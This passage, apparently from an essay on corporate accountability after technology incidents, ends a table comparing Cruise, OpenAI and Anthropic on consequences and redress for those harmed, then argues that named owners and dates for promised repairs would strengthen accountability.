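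| A consequence the leader cannot waive | No | Partly, since leaders lost their jobs but not for failing to repair | No | No |
| A say for the people harmed | No, a private settlement | No, a private settlement | Partly, since Hugging Face joined the investigation | Partly, through work with affected organisations |

Cruise scores best mainly because California could take its cars off the road. OpenAI and Anthropic were more open about what went wrong than Cruise was in its first days, but they have so far chosen most of their own reviewers, deadlines and penalties. Dealing with those harmed was also easier for them, because a harmed technology company can help repair its own systems in a way that a bereaved family cannot.

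Either developer could meet the first condition quickly by publishing a name and a date beside each promised repair. The choice of person would matter, because a head of security who cannot delay a test or launch would be in much the same position as Vasquez.
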